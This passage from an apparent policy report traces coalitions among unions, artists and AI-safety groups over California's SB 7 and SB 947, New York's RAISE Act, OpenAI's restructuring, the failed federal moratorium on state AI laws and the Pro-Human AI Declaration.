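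According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 7* (2025), legislators had already removed workers' right to appeal against the software's decisions, their right to sue and a ban on using the software to predict their behaviour. They had also reduced the civil penalty to a flat $500. The bill still applied to every employer in California, including state agencies and local governments, and covered independent contractors such as delivery drivers.

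In his veto message, Newsom objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that would apply to even the most innocuous tools. He also thought employers should be free to rely mainly on customer ratings, which can help them reward good workers. He wanted to see how forthcoming state privacy regulations worked before adding another law. His complaint about notices was reasonable, since the bill's definition could have covered software that scheduled shifts. His claim that the bill failed to address specific misuse was less convincing, because it expressly barred dismissal by software alone.

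The veto of SB 7 is also hard to reconcile with his reasons for rejecting SB 1047. He had criticised that bill for ignoring whether companies used AI to make critical decisions, which were the subject of SB 7. The number of businesses affected probably explains more than the principles he cited. The Senate's analysts listed eight organisations against SB 53 in its final form and about 70 against SB 7, including hospitals, grocers, county governments, Uber and dozens of local chambers of commerce. SB 53's main duties fell on a handful of companies, one of which supported the bill, and many of them already published documents similar to those it required.

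### Which groups supported each other's bills

The table combines the legislature's final list of supporters for each bill with a joint letter on that bill. Encode (2025) published the SB 53 letter of 7 August. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), a digital-rights group, published the SB 7 letter of 3 October, which came from the labour federation and its allies.

| Type of organisation | SB 53, frontier models | SB 7, automated management |
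|---|---|---|
| General unions | California Federation of Labor Unions, SEIU California, District Council of Iron Workers | California Federation of Labor Unions, SEIU California, Teamsters, nurses, teachers, machinists and others |
| Creative-sector bodies | None | International Cinematographers Guild, a local of the American Federation of Musicians, two other bodies of the film and stage crews' union IATSE |
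| AI-safety groups | Encode, Secure AI Project, Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research and others | None |

The three labour bodies that supported SB 53 had all supported SB 1047, so part of the 2024 alliance continued. This time the federation joined while legislators were still amending the bill. The federation and the Iron Workers were among the 34 signatories of the August letter, most of them safety groups, research organisations and small technology companies. The letter discussed hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but not jobs. A later letter to Newsom, which Encode (2025) also published, compared AI with social media and its harm to young people. StateScoop's *Advocacy groups urge Newsom to sign California's AI bill* named the Center for Digital Democracy and Tech Oversight California among that letter's signatories. The sponsors were adapting their case more to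 parents and critics of large technology companies than to unions.

The safety groups do not seem to have returned labour's support for SB 53. By 3 October they had their law and ten days left to help the federation get its own, but none of them signed that day's letter to Newsom, which 37 organisations did sign. SAG-AFTRA, by contrast, had kept campaigning for SB 1047 after winning its own bills.

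Five organisations appear on the final lists for both bills: the labour federation, SEIU California, the California Democratic Party, the philanthropic group Omidyar Network, and TechEquity Action, which campaigns on technology's effects on workers and tenants. TechEquity Action therefore came closer to linking the two camps than any safety group did.

A group's absence from a letter or list of supporters is weak evidence by itself that it did not support a bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis of SB 7's successor, lists only five supporters. The labour federation is not among them, although the analysis identifies it as the bill's sponsor and quotes its letter. SEIU California backed SB 53 without signing the August letter. The Electronic Frontier Foundation signed the October letter for SB 7 but is not on the Senate's list of that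 bill's supporters, which staff checked nearly two weeks after the letter.

SAG-AFTRA's absence from the SB 53 lists is especially hard to interpret. Senate staff checked their list on 9 September 2025. The union did not write to Newsom about SB 1047 until the same date in 2024, so a similar letter in 2025 could easily be missing from the lists. Its known efforts in 2025 were on other bills. It sponsored AB 412, on copyrighted training material, and in October it praised Newsom for signing SB 683, which protects performers' likenesses, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action ‘Against AI Abuse’*.

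The federation may never have asked safety groups to support SB 7, or the groups may have stayed out because small organisations often lobby only on subjects they know. They could also have helped privately. Safety groups are also missing from both of the fuller 2026 lists of supporters for the successor bill, so a clerical error is unlikely to explain their absence.

### The No Robo Bosses Act of 2026

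Senator Jerry McNerney, who had written SB 7, brought it back as SB 947, which at first went further in some respects. The version described in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 947* (2026) limited the use of a worker's personal data to set pay, banned decisions based on predictions of a worker's behaviour and let workers sue. Opponents complained that it undid concessions legislators had made on SB 7. The bill no longer contained any of the three provisions when it reached Newsom.

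The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), takes effect on 1 July 2027.

| Matter | SB 7, vetoed in 2025 | SB 947, signed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before an employer starts using the software | At least 30 days | Not required |
| Discipline or dismissal by software alone | Barred | Barred |
| If the software was the main basis | A person reviews its output and other evidence | A person must corroborate its output, or the employer cannot use it |
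| Customer ratings as the main evidence | Barred | No specific ban |
| Worker's access to data | A copy of the past 12 months' data | A "meaningful, objective description" |
| Independent contractors | Covered | Generally not covered |
| Civil penalty | Flat $500 | $500 per violation |

If a warehouse's software flags a packer as too slow and recommends dismissal, SB 947 requires the manager to find supporting evidence, such as the packer's work or a supervisor's evaluation. If a scanner fault caused the slow hours, the warehouse cannot rely on the software's output to dismiss her. If it dismisses her relying mainly on the software, it must tell her so in writing. In an enforcement case, once someone has shown that the software made the decision, the employer has to prove that it complied or did not rely mainly on the software. In this respect the new law is stronger than the bill Newsom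 vetoed.

She cannot sue under the new law herself, though. The labour commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors enforce it, according to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, 2026). The law also leaves out many of the people whose stories the unions told in 2025. The October letter described Amazon Flex drivers who lost work because of traffic jams and locked apartment buildings, and nurses whom gig companies removed from their apps for missing shifts while ill. SB 947 does not protect these workers unless they are legally classed as employees.

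Labour also had more political leverage in 2026. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that unions had chosen nine AI bills and warned Newsom that his decisions would affect their support for his expected presidential campaign. SAG-AFTRA, the Teamsters and the nurses' association were among the bills' sponsors. On 30 September, his last deadline for acting on bills as governor, Newsom finished deciding on the nine bills. The unions won seven. The two he vetoed would have protected health-care workers.

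The effect of this pressure is hard to separate from that of the amendments. The final bill dropped the advance notices and the ban on relying on customer ratings, the two features Newsom had criticised most specifically in 2025, so he could sign it without contradicting himself. But he also signed several other labour bills that day, including ones on information about layoffs caused by AI, AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms and software that infers workers' emotions (California Federation of Labor Unions, 2026). A union can offer a presidential candidate an endorsement, volunteers and members' votes, and few safety groups have anything comparable.

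The federation built this campaign without the safety groups. The California Legislature's *SB 947* lists musicians, teachers, the state's construction unions and the Electronic Frontier Foundation among the labour bill's supporters, but not the sponsors of SB 53. Tech Oversight California and Oakland Privacy, a local privacy group, had backed SB 53 and also backed the labour bill.

### New York's RAISE Act

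New York's legislature passed a frontier-model bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It was stricter than SB 53. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, and California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The bill also barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as SB 1047 would have done.

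Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, only after legislators had agreed to rewrite most of it along the lines of California's SB 53. The agreement removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and added an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Safety groups obtained a second state law, but the largest developers already had most of the same duties under California's law.

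Earlier the same month, Hochul had signed two bills that SAG-AFTRA supported. One requires advertisers to disclose synthetic performers, and the other requires heirs' consent for commercial use of a dead person's likeness. As in California in 2024, performers and safety groups had separate bills before the governor. Unlike California's governor, Hochul also signed the safety bill, though in a much weaker form.

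### The campaign against OpenAI's conversion

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit whose stated aim was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most work at least as well as people) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary under the non-profit's control. In December 2024 it said it wanted to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a public purpose. The non-profit would receive shares but would no longer run the business. OpenAI argued that it needed a more conventional structure to raise the large sums that AI development required.

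Critics focused on the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, because both supervise charities' assets and could have gone to court to stop the plan. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California non-profits led by the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity, asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect the charity's assets. More than 50 organisations had joined its appeal by April 2025. Some labour groups signed, but foundations and community organisations led the coalition, and unions put far less effort into the campaign than into SB 7.

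*Not For Private Gain*, an open letter to both attorneys general, appeared later in April. Its signatories included former OpenAI employees, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart. They argued that no price could compensate the public for the loss of the non-profit's control over OpenAI, because the non-profit existed to keep a dangerous technology safe, not to raise money for good causes.

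The two appeals supported each other, but OpenAI could still have made a deal with one side alone. EyesOnOpenAI was mainly concerned with the value and independence of the charity. OpenAI could have largely met that demand by giving a very large sum to an independent foundation, which would have left the safety campaigners with nothing. It could also have kept the non-profit formally in charge but given it too small a share of the company's wealth to satisfy EyesOnOpenAI.

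On 5 May OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control after all. It said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. This is unusually direct evidence that outside pressure mattered, although the officials' legal powers must have counted for more than any letter.

### The subpoenas

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a competing company, was suing it over the same conversion. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI used that lawsuit to send subpoenas, legal demands for documents, to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. They included the safety groups Encode and the Future of Life Institute; the Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies; and the San Francisco Foundation, one of the charities behind EyesOnOpenAI.

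Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, made his subpoena public in October, soon after Newsom signed SB 53. He wrote that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home while he and his wife were having dinner. OpenAI wanted his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees about SB 53. Calvin called this intimidation and said Musk did not fund Encode. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said OpenAI had asked for records of his group's conversations with journalists, partner organisations and others about the restructuring.

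OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the conversion, and Kwon said this raised fair questions about who was funding the company's critics and whether they were coordinating with Musk. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53.

His explanation is somewhat plausible, because Encode had chosen to take part in the lawsuit and the Future of Life Institute had taken money from Musk's foundation. But it does not easily account for the demand for messages about SB 53, which had nothing to do with OpenAI's ownership. Some people inside the company were uneasy. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". Even if OpenAI only wanted to know about Musk, a subpoena is a far greater burden, in legal fees and time, for a group with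 a handful of staff than for a company of OpenAI's size.

### The October 2025 settlement

On 28 October the two attorneys general allowed the restructuring to proceed, subject to conditions. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. It received a stake of about 26 per cent, then worth some $130 billion. The foundation's safety committee can stop the company from releasing a model. On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The company must also notify the attorneys general of significant changes to its governance.

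The safety campaigners thus obtained more legal protection than OpenAI's original plan had offered. It was unclear whether the foundation would use its powers, because nearly all of its directors also sat on the company's board. The settlement required that within a year at least two directors, including the head of the safety committee, not sit on that board. Members of EyesOnOpenAI had wanted a charity independent of the company but did not get one. Public Citizen, a consumer-rights group that had opposed the conversion from the start, predicted that the foundation would do little to restrain the business it nominally controlled.

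## The campaign against a federal ban on state AI laws in 2025

While California and New York were working on their bills, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Unions, safety groups, musicians, children's charities and Republican governors opposed the ban, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Its supporters tried again that autumn to add it to a defence bill but failed, and President Trump then issued an executive order against state AI laws. The opposition was much larger and more varied than the coalition for SB 1047, but its members only had to agree to oppose the ban.

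### Why the ban threatened every partner

A federal law can override state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. Some federal laws set minimum standards and let states add stricter rules, while others prohibit stricter state rules. The 2025 ban, usually called the moratorium, would have blocked state AI rules without setting any federal ones.

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, so most of the laws the groups had won or hoped to win were state laws. The moratorium covered existing and future state laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems. Safety groups stood to lose SB 53 and the RAISE Act before either became law. Unions could have lost any state rule on software used to schedule or dismiss workers, and parents' groups could have lost any rule on chatbots used by children.

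Performers had more to lose from the ban than record companies and publishers did. The companies could still have sued AI developers over training because copyright is federal law, but performers' rights in their voices and faces come almost entirely from state law. The best-known of these state protections was the ELVIS Act, which Tennessee's musicians won in 2024. Privacy Daily's *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won't Impact Tennessee Copyright Law* (2025) explains that the Act created liability for using AI to copy a person's voice or likeness without permission.

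### Several letters against one clause

Demand Progress, a non-profit that campaigns on technology policy, organised the broadest letter, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), which went to the House on 19 May. The signatories admitted that they would "undoubtedly disagree with each other" about other parts of the budget bill. They included Encode and the Distributed AI Research Institute, whose founder, Timnit Gebru, had attacked the pause letter two years earlier. The letter was mostly about discrimination, deepfakes and chatbots that harm children, with half a sentence on biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure.

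Artists and unions also wrote separately. The Human Artistry Campaign's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) warned that the ban would threaten state laws on deepfakes and on disclosing training data. It accepted that some subjects need a uniform national rule, but objected that Congress was offering no basic federal protection in return.

The AFL-CIO (2025) and 32 other union bodies told senators that nobody could predict what harm AI would do "next year, let alone over the next 10 years". Safety groups also cite this uncertainty as a reason to act early, but the unions' examples were nurses' schedules, the surveillance of warehouse workers and stolen likenesses. The unions called the ban one of many reasons to oppose the budget bill, so they did not have to give up anything they wanted to fight the ban.

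| Date | Organiser | Unions and creative bodies among the signatories | AI-safety groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May | Demand Progress | SEIU, National Nurses United, American Federation of Musicians, Actors' Equity | Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation |
| 23 May | Human Artistry Campaign | SAG-AFTRA, IATSE, Recording Academy, independent record labels | None |
| 18 June | AFL-CIO | SAG-AFTRA, Writers Guild East, electricians, ironworkers, car workers | None |
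| 30 June | Common Sense Media, Encode and others | American Federation of Teachers, Music Artists Coalition, Society of Composers & Lyricists | Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Future of Life Institute |

The musicians' union AFM asked its members to email their senators (*Eliminate State AI Regulation Ban from Reconciliation Bill*, 2025), and the Dramatists Guild gave playwrights a script for phoning theirs (*Action Alert Oppose AI Moratorium One Big Beautiful Bill Act*). Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which lobbies for AI regulation in Washington, worked with Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Transparency Coalition to organise a letter from state legislators of both parties in all 50 states, according to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*.

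The safety groups adopted their partners' language. In a statement quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, Encode spoke of deepfake pornography and scams against elderly people. This made sense tactically, because few senators would have defended a state's right to regulate hypothetical superintelligence. But as a result, the campaign did little to persuade anyone of the groups' main concern.

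Conservatives who opposed the ban had their own reasons. In *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf that the ban would undo a child-protection law her colleagues had just passed, and that they could not act again for two years. According to the Tech Oversight Project (2025), Mike Davis, a lawyer close to Trump, feared that under the ban AI companies would ignore Texas and Florida laws against censoring conservatives.

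### Broadband money and the Senate's rules

The House had put the moratorium in a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most bills need. But the Senate's Byrd rule keeps provisions with no real effect on the budget out of such bills. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore tied the ban to federal broadband grants.

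Linking the ban to broadband funding created new opponents. Cruz's bill offered states $500 million in new money, but critics warned that a state that regulated AI could also lose its share of the existing $42 billion broadband programme. Republicans from rural states who had no opinion about AI now had to consider whether the ban would leave their voters without an internet connection. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, says the bill was redrafted several times after the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, raised concerns.

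### The Cruz-Blackburn compromise

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the ban's most vocal Republican critic in the Senate. She wanted to protect the ELVIS Act and children's online safety. Cruz insisted on 26 June that his text did not affect the Act, but three days later he agreed to change the text. The Hill's *GOP senators reach deal on AI regulation ban* lists new exceptions for state laws on deceptive practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse material and publicity rights, including the right to control one's likeness. The deal also shortened the proposed ban from ten years to five. Blackburn thought it would also help her Kids Online Safety Act through Cruz's committee, according to a Politico report cited in Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*.

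The exceptions protected a state law only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. That night Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, an analysis for the legal research group LawAI, argued that this condition would probably defeat the exceptions. If Tennessee tried to enforce the ELVIS Act against a company that sold a voice-cloning tool, the company could reply that the Act falls almost entirely on AI products, so the burden is disproportionate and the exception does not apply. Arnold and Bullock thought that companies could probably go to court themselves to block enforcement.

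The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defended the new wording as a list of examples of general laws that the ban already exempted. But the earlier draft had exempted general laws without any test of burden, and the compromise added one. Calemine (2025), the AFL-CIO's director of government affairs, called the compromise "dangerously worse" for this reason. Even common law, the judge-made rules under which people sue for negligence or fraud, would have had to pass the test.

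On Monday 30 June, advocacy groups sent LawAI's analysis to Senate leaders. More than 130 organisations made the same point about the burden clause in the letter that Common Sense Media and Encode helped lead. Meanwhile, Davis rang the broadcaster Steve Bannon at 8 a.m. and asked to use the first hour of Bannon's programme, *War Room*, to attack the ban, according to The Verge's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*. Both men then reportedly phoned Blackburn's office.

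| Who | What the compromise offered | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Musicians and performers | An exception for likeness laws, subject to the burden test | Four music organisations signed the 130-group letter; Writers Guild East asked people to phone senators |
| Children's groups | Exceptions for online safety and abuse material, subject to the same test | Common Sense Media "strongly" opposed it |
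| Unions | Five years instead of ten | AFL-CIO and the dockworkers' union opposed it |
| AI-safety groups | Five years instead of ten | ARI publicised the loophole |
| Blackburn | Protection for Tennessee's laws and a better chance for her children's bill | Accepted on Sunday, withdrew on Monday |

IAPP's *Competing Republican visions for tech policy in the 118th Congress* recounts that Blackburn asked Cruz to remove the burden clause and left the deal when he refused. She then joined the Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey in an amendment to remove the whole moratorium. She had been willing to accept a ban on state protections covering warehouse workers and frontier models, but changed her mind because it did not reliably preserve protections for musicians and children.

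The compromise offered the creative sector a separate deal, and the creative bodies that responded publicly rejected it. Their refusal is less impressive than it looks, because they had good reason to think the exception would not work. If Cruz had deleted the burden clause, musicians would have had a real choice between their own protection and everyone else's, and nobody knows which they would have chosen.

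### How much the coalition had to do with it

The 99 to 1 vote overstates how many senators opposed the ban. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so four Republican votes were enough to remove it if all the Democrats and independents voted the same way. A reporter quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* counted three likely Republican votes against Cruz after Blackburn withdrew, and Davis replied that there were more. Once Cruz saw that he would lose, he and his allies voted to remove his own provision. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, the only senator to vote the other way, was opposing every amendment on principle, according to Mowshowitz.

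Republican divisions therefore explain most of the result. Inside Privacy counted 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents. Marjorie Taylor Greene had said she would vote against the whole budget bill if it returned to the House with the ban in it, which gave the party's leaders a reason to drop the ban. Trump might have held his party together, but Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) points out that he had never said anything specific about the ban. Supporters of the ban included Microsoft, Meta and two of Trump's technology advisers.

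The advocacy groups probably changed the outcome on the last day. Blackburn had already agreed to a compromise. Within hours, safety groups and their partners gave senators a legal analysis, which was the source of the objection that ended the deal. IAPP attributes her reversal to the 130-group letter, while Transformer also credits the calls from Bannon and Davis. Their effects are hard to separate because everyone reached her on the same day. The pressure would have achieved little, though, if she had represented a state without a music industry or if Cruz had not needed her vote.

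In Transformer's view, a ban limited to laws like SB 1047 would have passed. That is a guess, but Blackburn's acceptance of the first deal supports it. The safety groups had helped save their state bills by defending laws that more senators cared about.

The victory may have hurt the creative sector. According to IAPP, the leaders of both commerce committees were frustrated with Blackburn, and her other priorities, including the NO FAKES Act on digital replicas, became much less likely to advance.

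### The defence bill and the December order

In November, House majority leader Steve Scalise tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. This time Trump publicly backed the idea, complaining of "overregulation by the States" and calling for a single federal standard (quoted in JURIST, *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation*, 2025).

More than 250 organisations signed Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), up from the 140 or so opponents that Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* had reported in the summer. SAG-AFTRA, which had previously signed only the artists' and unions' letters, signed alongside Encode and another safety group, the Alliance for Secure AI. The AFL-CIO wrote on behalf of 64 unions with nearly 15 million members the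 next day. ARI publicised a letter from more than 290 state lawmakers (MacKenzie, *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*).

On 2 December Scalise conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). This second victory is better evidence of the coalition's strength than the first, because the president now supported preemption and the Byrd rule did not apply. But many of the same Republicans still objected to preemption. Scalise said he was looking for another bill to use.

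Trump signed his executive order on 11 December. He could not repeal state laws himself, so he directed federal officials to act against them. The order gives the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court (Federal Register, 2025). The commerce secretary has 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws, and states that have them lose access to part of the federal broadband money, as far as federal law allows. The Federal Communications Commission must also consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones. Such a standard would affect SB 53 most, since most of that law's duties concern disclosure.

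The order also directs Trump's advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress. The draft must not preempt state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure or how state governments buy and use AI. The order calls for respect for copyright too, but it has no exception for likeness laws, workplace rules or catastrophic risk. Even the exception for child safety applies only to the proposed legislation, not to the task force's lawsuits.

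### Whether a shared veto is an alliance on policy

Encode, ARI and LawAI used their staff time and legal skill to defend laws that protected musicians and children, and the unions and guilds used some of their influence with senators. The groups therefore helped each other, and they renewed the campaign within five months. Demand Progress renewed it again in 2026, with more than 130 groups, against another preemption proposal, the Great American AI Act (Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*). By these measures, the campaign did better than the one for SB 1047.

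A single vote protected every group's laws, so no group had to choose between its own cause and a partner's. The safety groups did face that choice over SB 7, the labour federation's bill, and none of them appears among its supporters.

The partners also never agreed on what federal law they would accept. Demand Progress told the Senate in June that "there is no version of this AI moratorium that makes it acceptable" (Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025)). The artists objected that Congress had offered nothing in return. IATSE, the film and stage crews' union, condemned the December order but agreed with Trump that the country needed a national framework. A federal law that protected likenesses but overrode state AI laws on everything else would therefore divide the partners much more than Cruz's compromise had.

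On 20 March 2026, the White House proposed a framework that would override state AI rules, but it also asked Congress for a law against the abuse of digital replicas. SAG-AFTRA had signed the letter against preemption four months earlier. In a statement quoted in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA ‘Strongly Supports’ Trump’s AI Policy Framework, Says Members ‘Deserve Protection’*, the union welcomed the framework and urged Congress to pass the NO FAKES Act. It did not endorse overriding state rules, nor did it object to doing so in the passages TheWrap quoted.

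## From the superintelligence statement to the Pro-Human AI Declaration, October 2025 to March 2026

While Congress was arguing over state AI laws in late 2025, the Future of Life Institute was recruiting artists, churches and unions to support its own demands. In October it published a call to prohibit superintelligence, which it defined as AI that could outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Three of the entertainers who signed it helped found the Creators Coalition on AI in December. In January 2026 the institute brought about 90 people to New Orleans to agree on a wider set of aims, the Pro-Human AI Declaration. The actors' and teachers' unions endorsed it in March. The declaration commits the unions to very little, and its most specific demands are ones safety groups already had.

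### The statement against superintelligence

The institute released the one-sentence statement on 22 October 2025. The signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The institute's 2023 letter had asked for a six-month pause, which Silicon Valley ignored (Semafor, 2025, *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"*). The new demand had no end date, and it didn't specify who would decide that scientists agreed or how anyone would measure the public's consent.

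Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, denied that it was a ban in the usual sense and called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The wording requires more than that, because a company that convinced every scientist its system was safe would still have to wait for the public to agree.

The Future of Life Institute soon counted almost 65,000 signatories, including Kate Bush, Grimes, Stephen Fry, Natasha Lyonne and Joseph Gordon-Levitt. TheWrap's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Calls to Stop AI Superintelligence Development* also lists the musician will.i.am and Daniel Kwan, who co-directed *Everything Everywhere All at Once*. The institute named no union leader among its prominent supporters. Some union officials may have signed, but the institute was advertising the variety of its supporters and would probably have mentioned a national union president.

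The artists' reasons differed. Fry feared a power that people could neither understand nor control, which is the safety groups' argument. Gordon-Levitt asked whether AI needed to "imitate humans, groom our kids, turn us all into slop junkies", and said this was what the big companies meant by superintelligence. These abilities don't meet the institute's definition of superintelligence, because a chatbot can do all of those things while being much less capable than the people using it. He was mostly objecting to products already on sale, which the prohibition would not have covered.

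Max Tegmark, then the institute's president, claimed that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". In the poll behind this figure, 5 per cent supported the existing, unregulated way of developing AI, while 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Tegmark's 95 per cent includes both this clear majority and everyone who wanted something milder.

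### The Creators Coalition on AI

Gordon-Levitt announced the Creators Coalition on AI on 16 December 2025. In HitRecord's *Announcing the Creators' Coalition on AI* he credited the idea to Kwan, who had produced a documentary about AI. Movieguide's *Who's Leading the Charge of Hollywood Stars Fighting Back on AI?* lists 18 founders. Most, such as the director Sian Heder and the screenwriter David Goyer, make films or television. The others include Tim Friedlander, president of the National Association of Voice Actors, which had supported California's training-data bill, AB 412; four people who work for the Berggruen Institute, a think tank; and Randima Fernando, who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology.

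The organisers had spent over six months talking to leaders and members of Hollywood's main unions, guilds, studios and agencies, according to downthetubes' *Creators Coalition on AI gathers steam*. FutureParty reported that Disney's deal with OpenAI hastened the launch. As The Decoder's *Oscar winners and Hollywood A-listers launch coalition to set AI rules* explains, the coalition does not oppose AI outright. It has four aims:

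- consent and fair pay when companies train AI on creative work
- protection for jobs in the industry
- safeguards against deepfakes and other misuse
- a continuing place for human creativity.

These are close to what the Hollywood unions had been asking for since 2023, but the coalition is not a union and cannot negotiate a contract. It planned to begin as an advisory council for studios, guilds and productions. It also wanted to include YouTubers and podcasters, few of whom have a union to bargain for them. Gordon-Levitt, quoted in PetaPixel's *Creators Coalition Will Face Down the Threat From Generative AI* (2026), spoke of public pressure, collective action, possibly lawsuits and eventually legislation. It may be hard to advise the studios while suing AI companies that the studios do business with. The founders also faced disagreement among creators, which Kwan and Gordon-Levitt discussed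 in January in HitRecord's *The AI debate is fracturing the creator community*.

The coalition is linked to the safety groups through individual founders. At least three of the 18, Kwan, Lyonne and Gordon-Levitt, had signed the superintelligence statement two months earlier, publicly endorsing the safety groups' most radical demand. The founders left that demand out of the coalition's programme, which was probably sensible for an organisation hoping to advise the whole industry. None of the programme's four aims would require a developer to test a frontier model or slow its work, and a studio could accept all four without having an opinion on superintelligence.

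### The meeting in New Orleans

The institute involved unions much earlier in its next project. Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, reports that the participants wrote the declaration in several workshops and then met in New Orleans to ratify it. AIChief (2026), summarising a report by The Verge, mentions an earlier meeting in Manhattan and says the organisers deliberately excluded the AI industry. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), helped draft the declaration but did not travel to New Orleans.

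The Verge described the meeting as secret. According to the excerpt of its report in the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), about 90 guests arrived at a Marriott hotel without knowing who else the organisers had invited. Church leaders and conservative academics sat beside union representatives, and progressives who had urged Bernie Sanders to run for president met commentators from Donald Trump's movement. The Verge placed the meeting in early January, but the institute's own text gives 26 to 28 January.

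Marianna Richardson, communications director of the G20 Interfaith Forum, a signatory, wrote a longer account of the meeting in *Keep the Future Human*. She reported that Anthony Aguirre, the institute's chief executive, opened it by describing a "race to replace". He argued that companies had begun by competing for people's attention and were now building substitutes for people's relationships and work. He thought superintelligence would absorb power instead of giving it to whoever built it, and he wanted AI kept as a tool for purposes such as developing drugs or treating cancer.

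The guests then discussed whether AI would concentrate wealth, erode human dignity and reduce privacy. They wanted stronger unions and community organisations as a check on the companies. They also talked about lost jobs, reviving manufacturing, chatbots that imitate intimacy, and religious congregations that felt unprepared for AI. These concerns gave unions and churches a reason to meet, because both are institutions that people belong to and could lose their purpose if machines take over work and companionship.

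Hardin says a coalition wrote and ratified the declaration, while Richardson recalls the organisers introducing a final proclamation at the end of the conference. Both accounts can be true if most of the text was written at the earlier workshops. But guests who did not know who else was coming can hardly have negotiated the wording with one another beforehand, so many of them probably approved a nearly finished text.

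### What the 33 principles ask for

The institute published the declaration on 4 March. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reported 34 principles, but *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) contains 33, under five themes.

| Theme | Principles | Main demands | Groups they serve best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | 7 | No superintelligence until it is safe and has public support; off-switches; outside review of some systems before development | Safety groups |
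| Avoiding concentration of power | 6 | No monopolies or bailouts; broadly shared benefits; democratic support for major changes to work | Unions, small businesses, critics of large companies |
| Protecting the human experience | 7 | No exploiting or addicting children; chatbot tests for harm to mental health; labels on AI content | Family and faith groups; labels also help artists |
| Human agency and liberty | 6 | No legal personhood for AI; privacy; freedom of speech and religion | Faith groups, conservatives, privacy campaigners |
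| Responsibility and accountability for AI companies | 7 | Liability for developers; criminal penalties for some executives; independent safety standards | Safety groups, parents |

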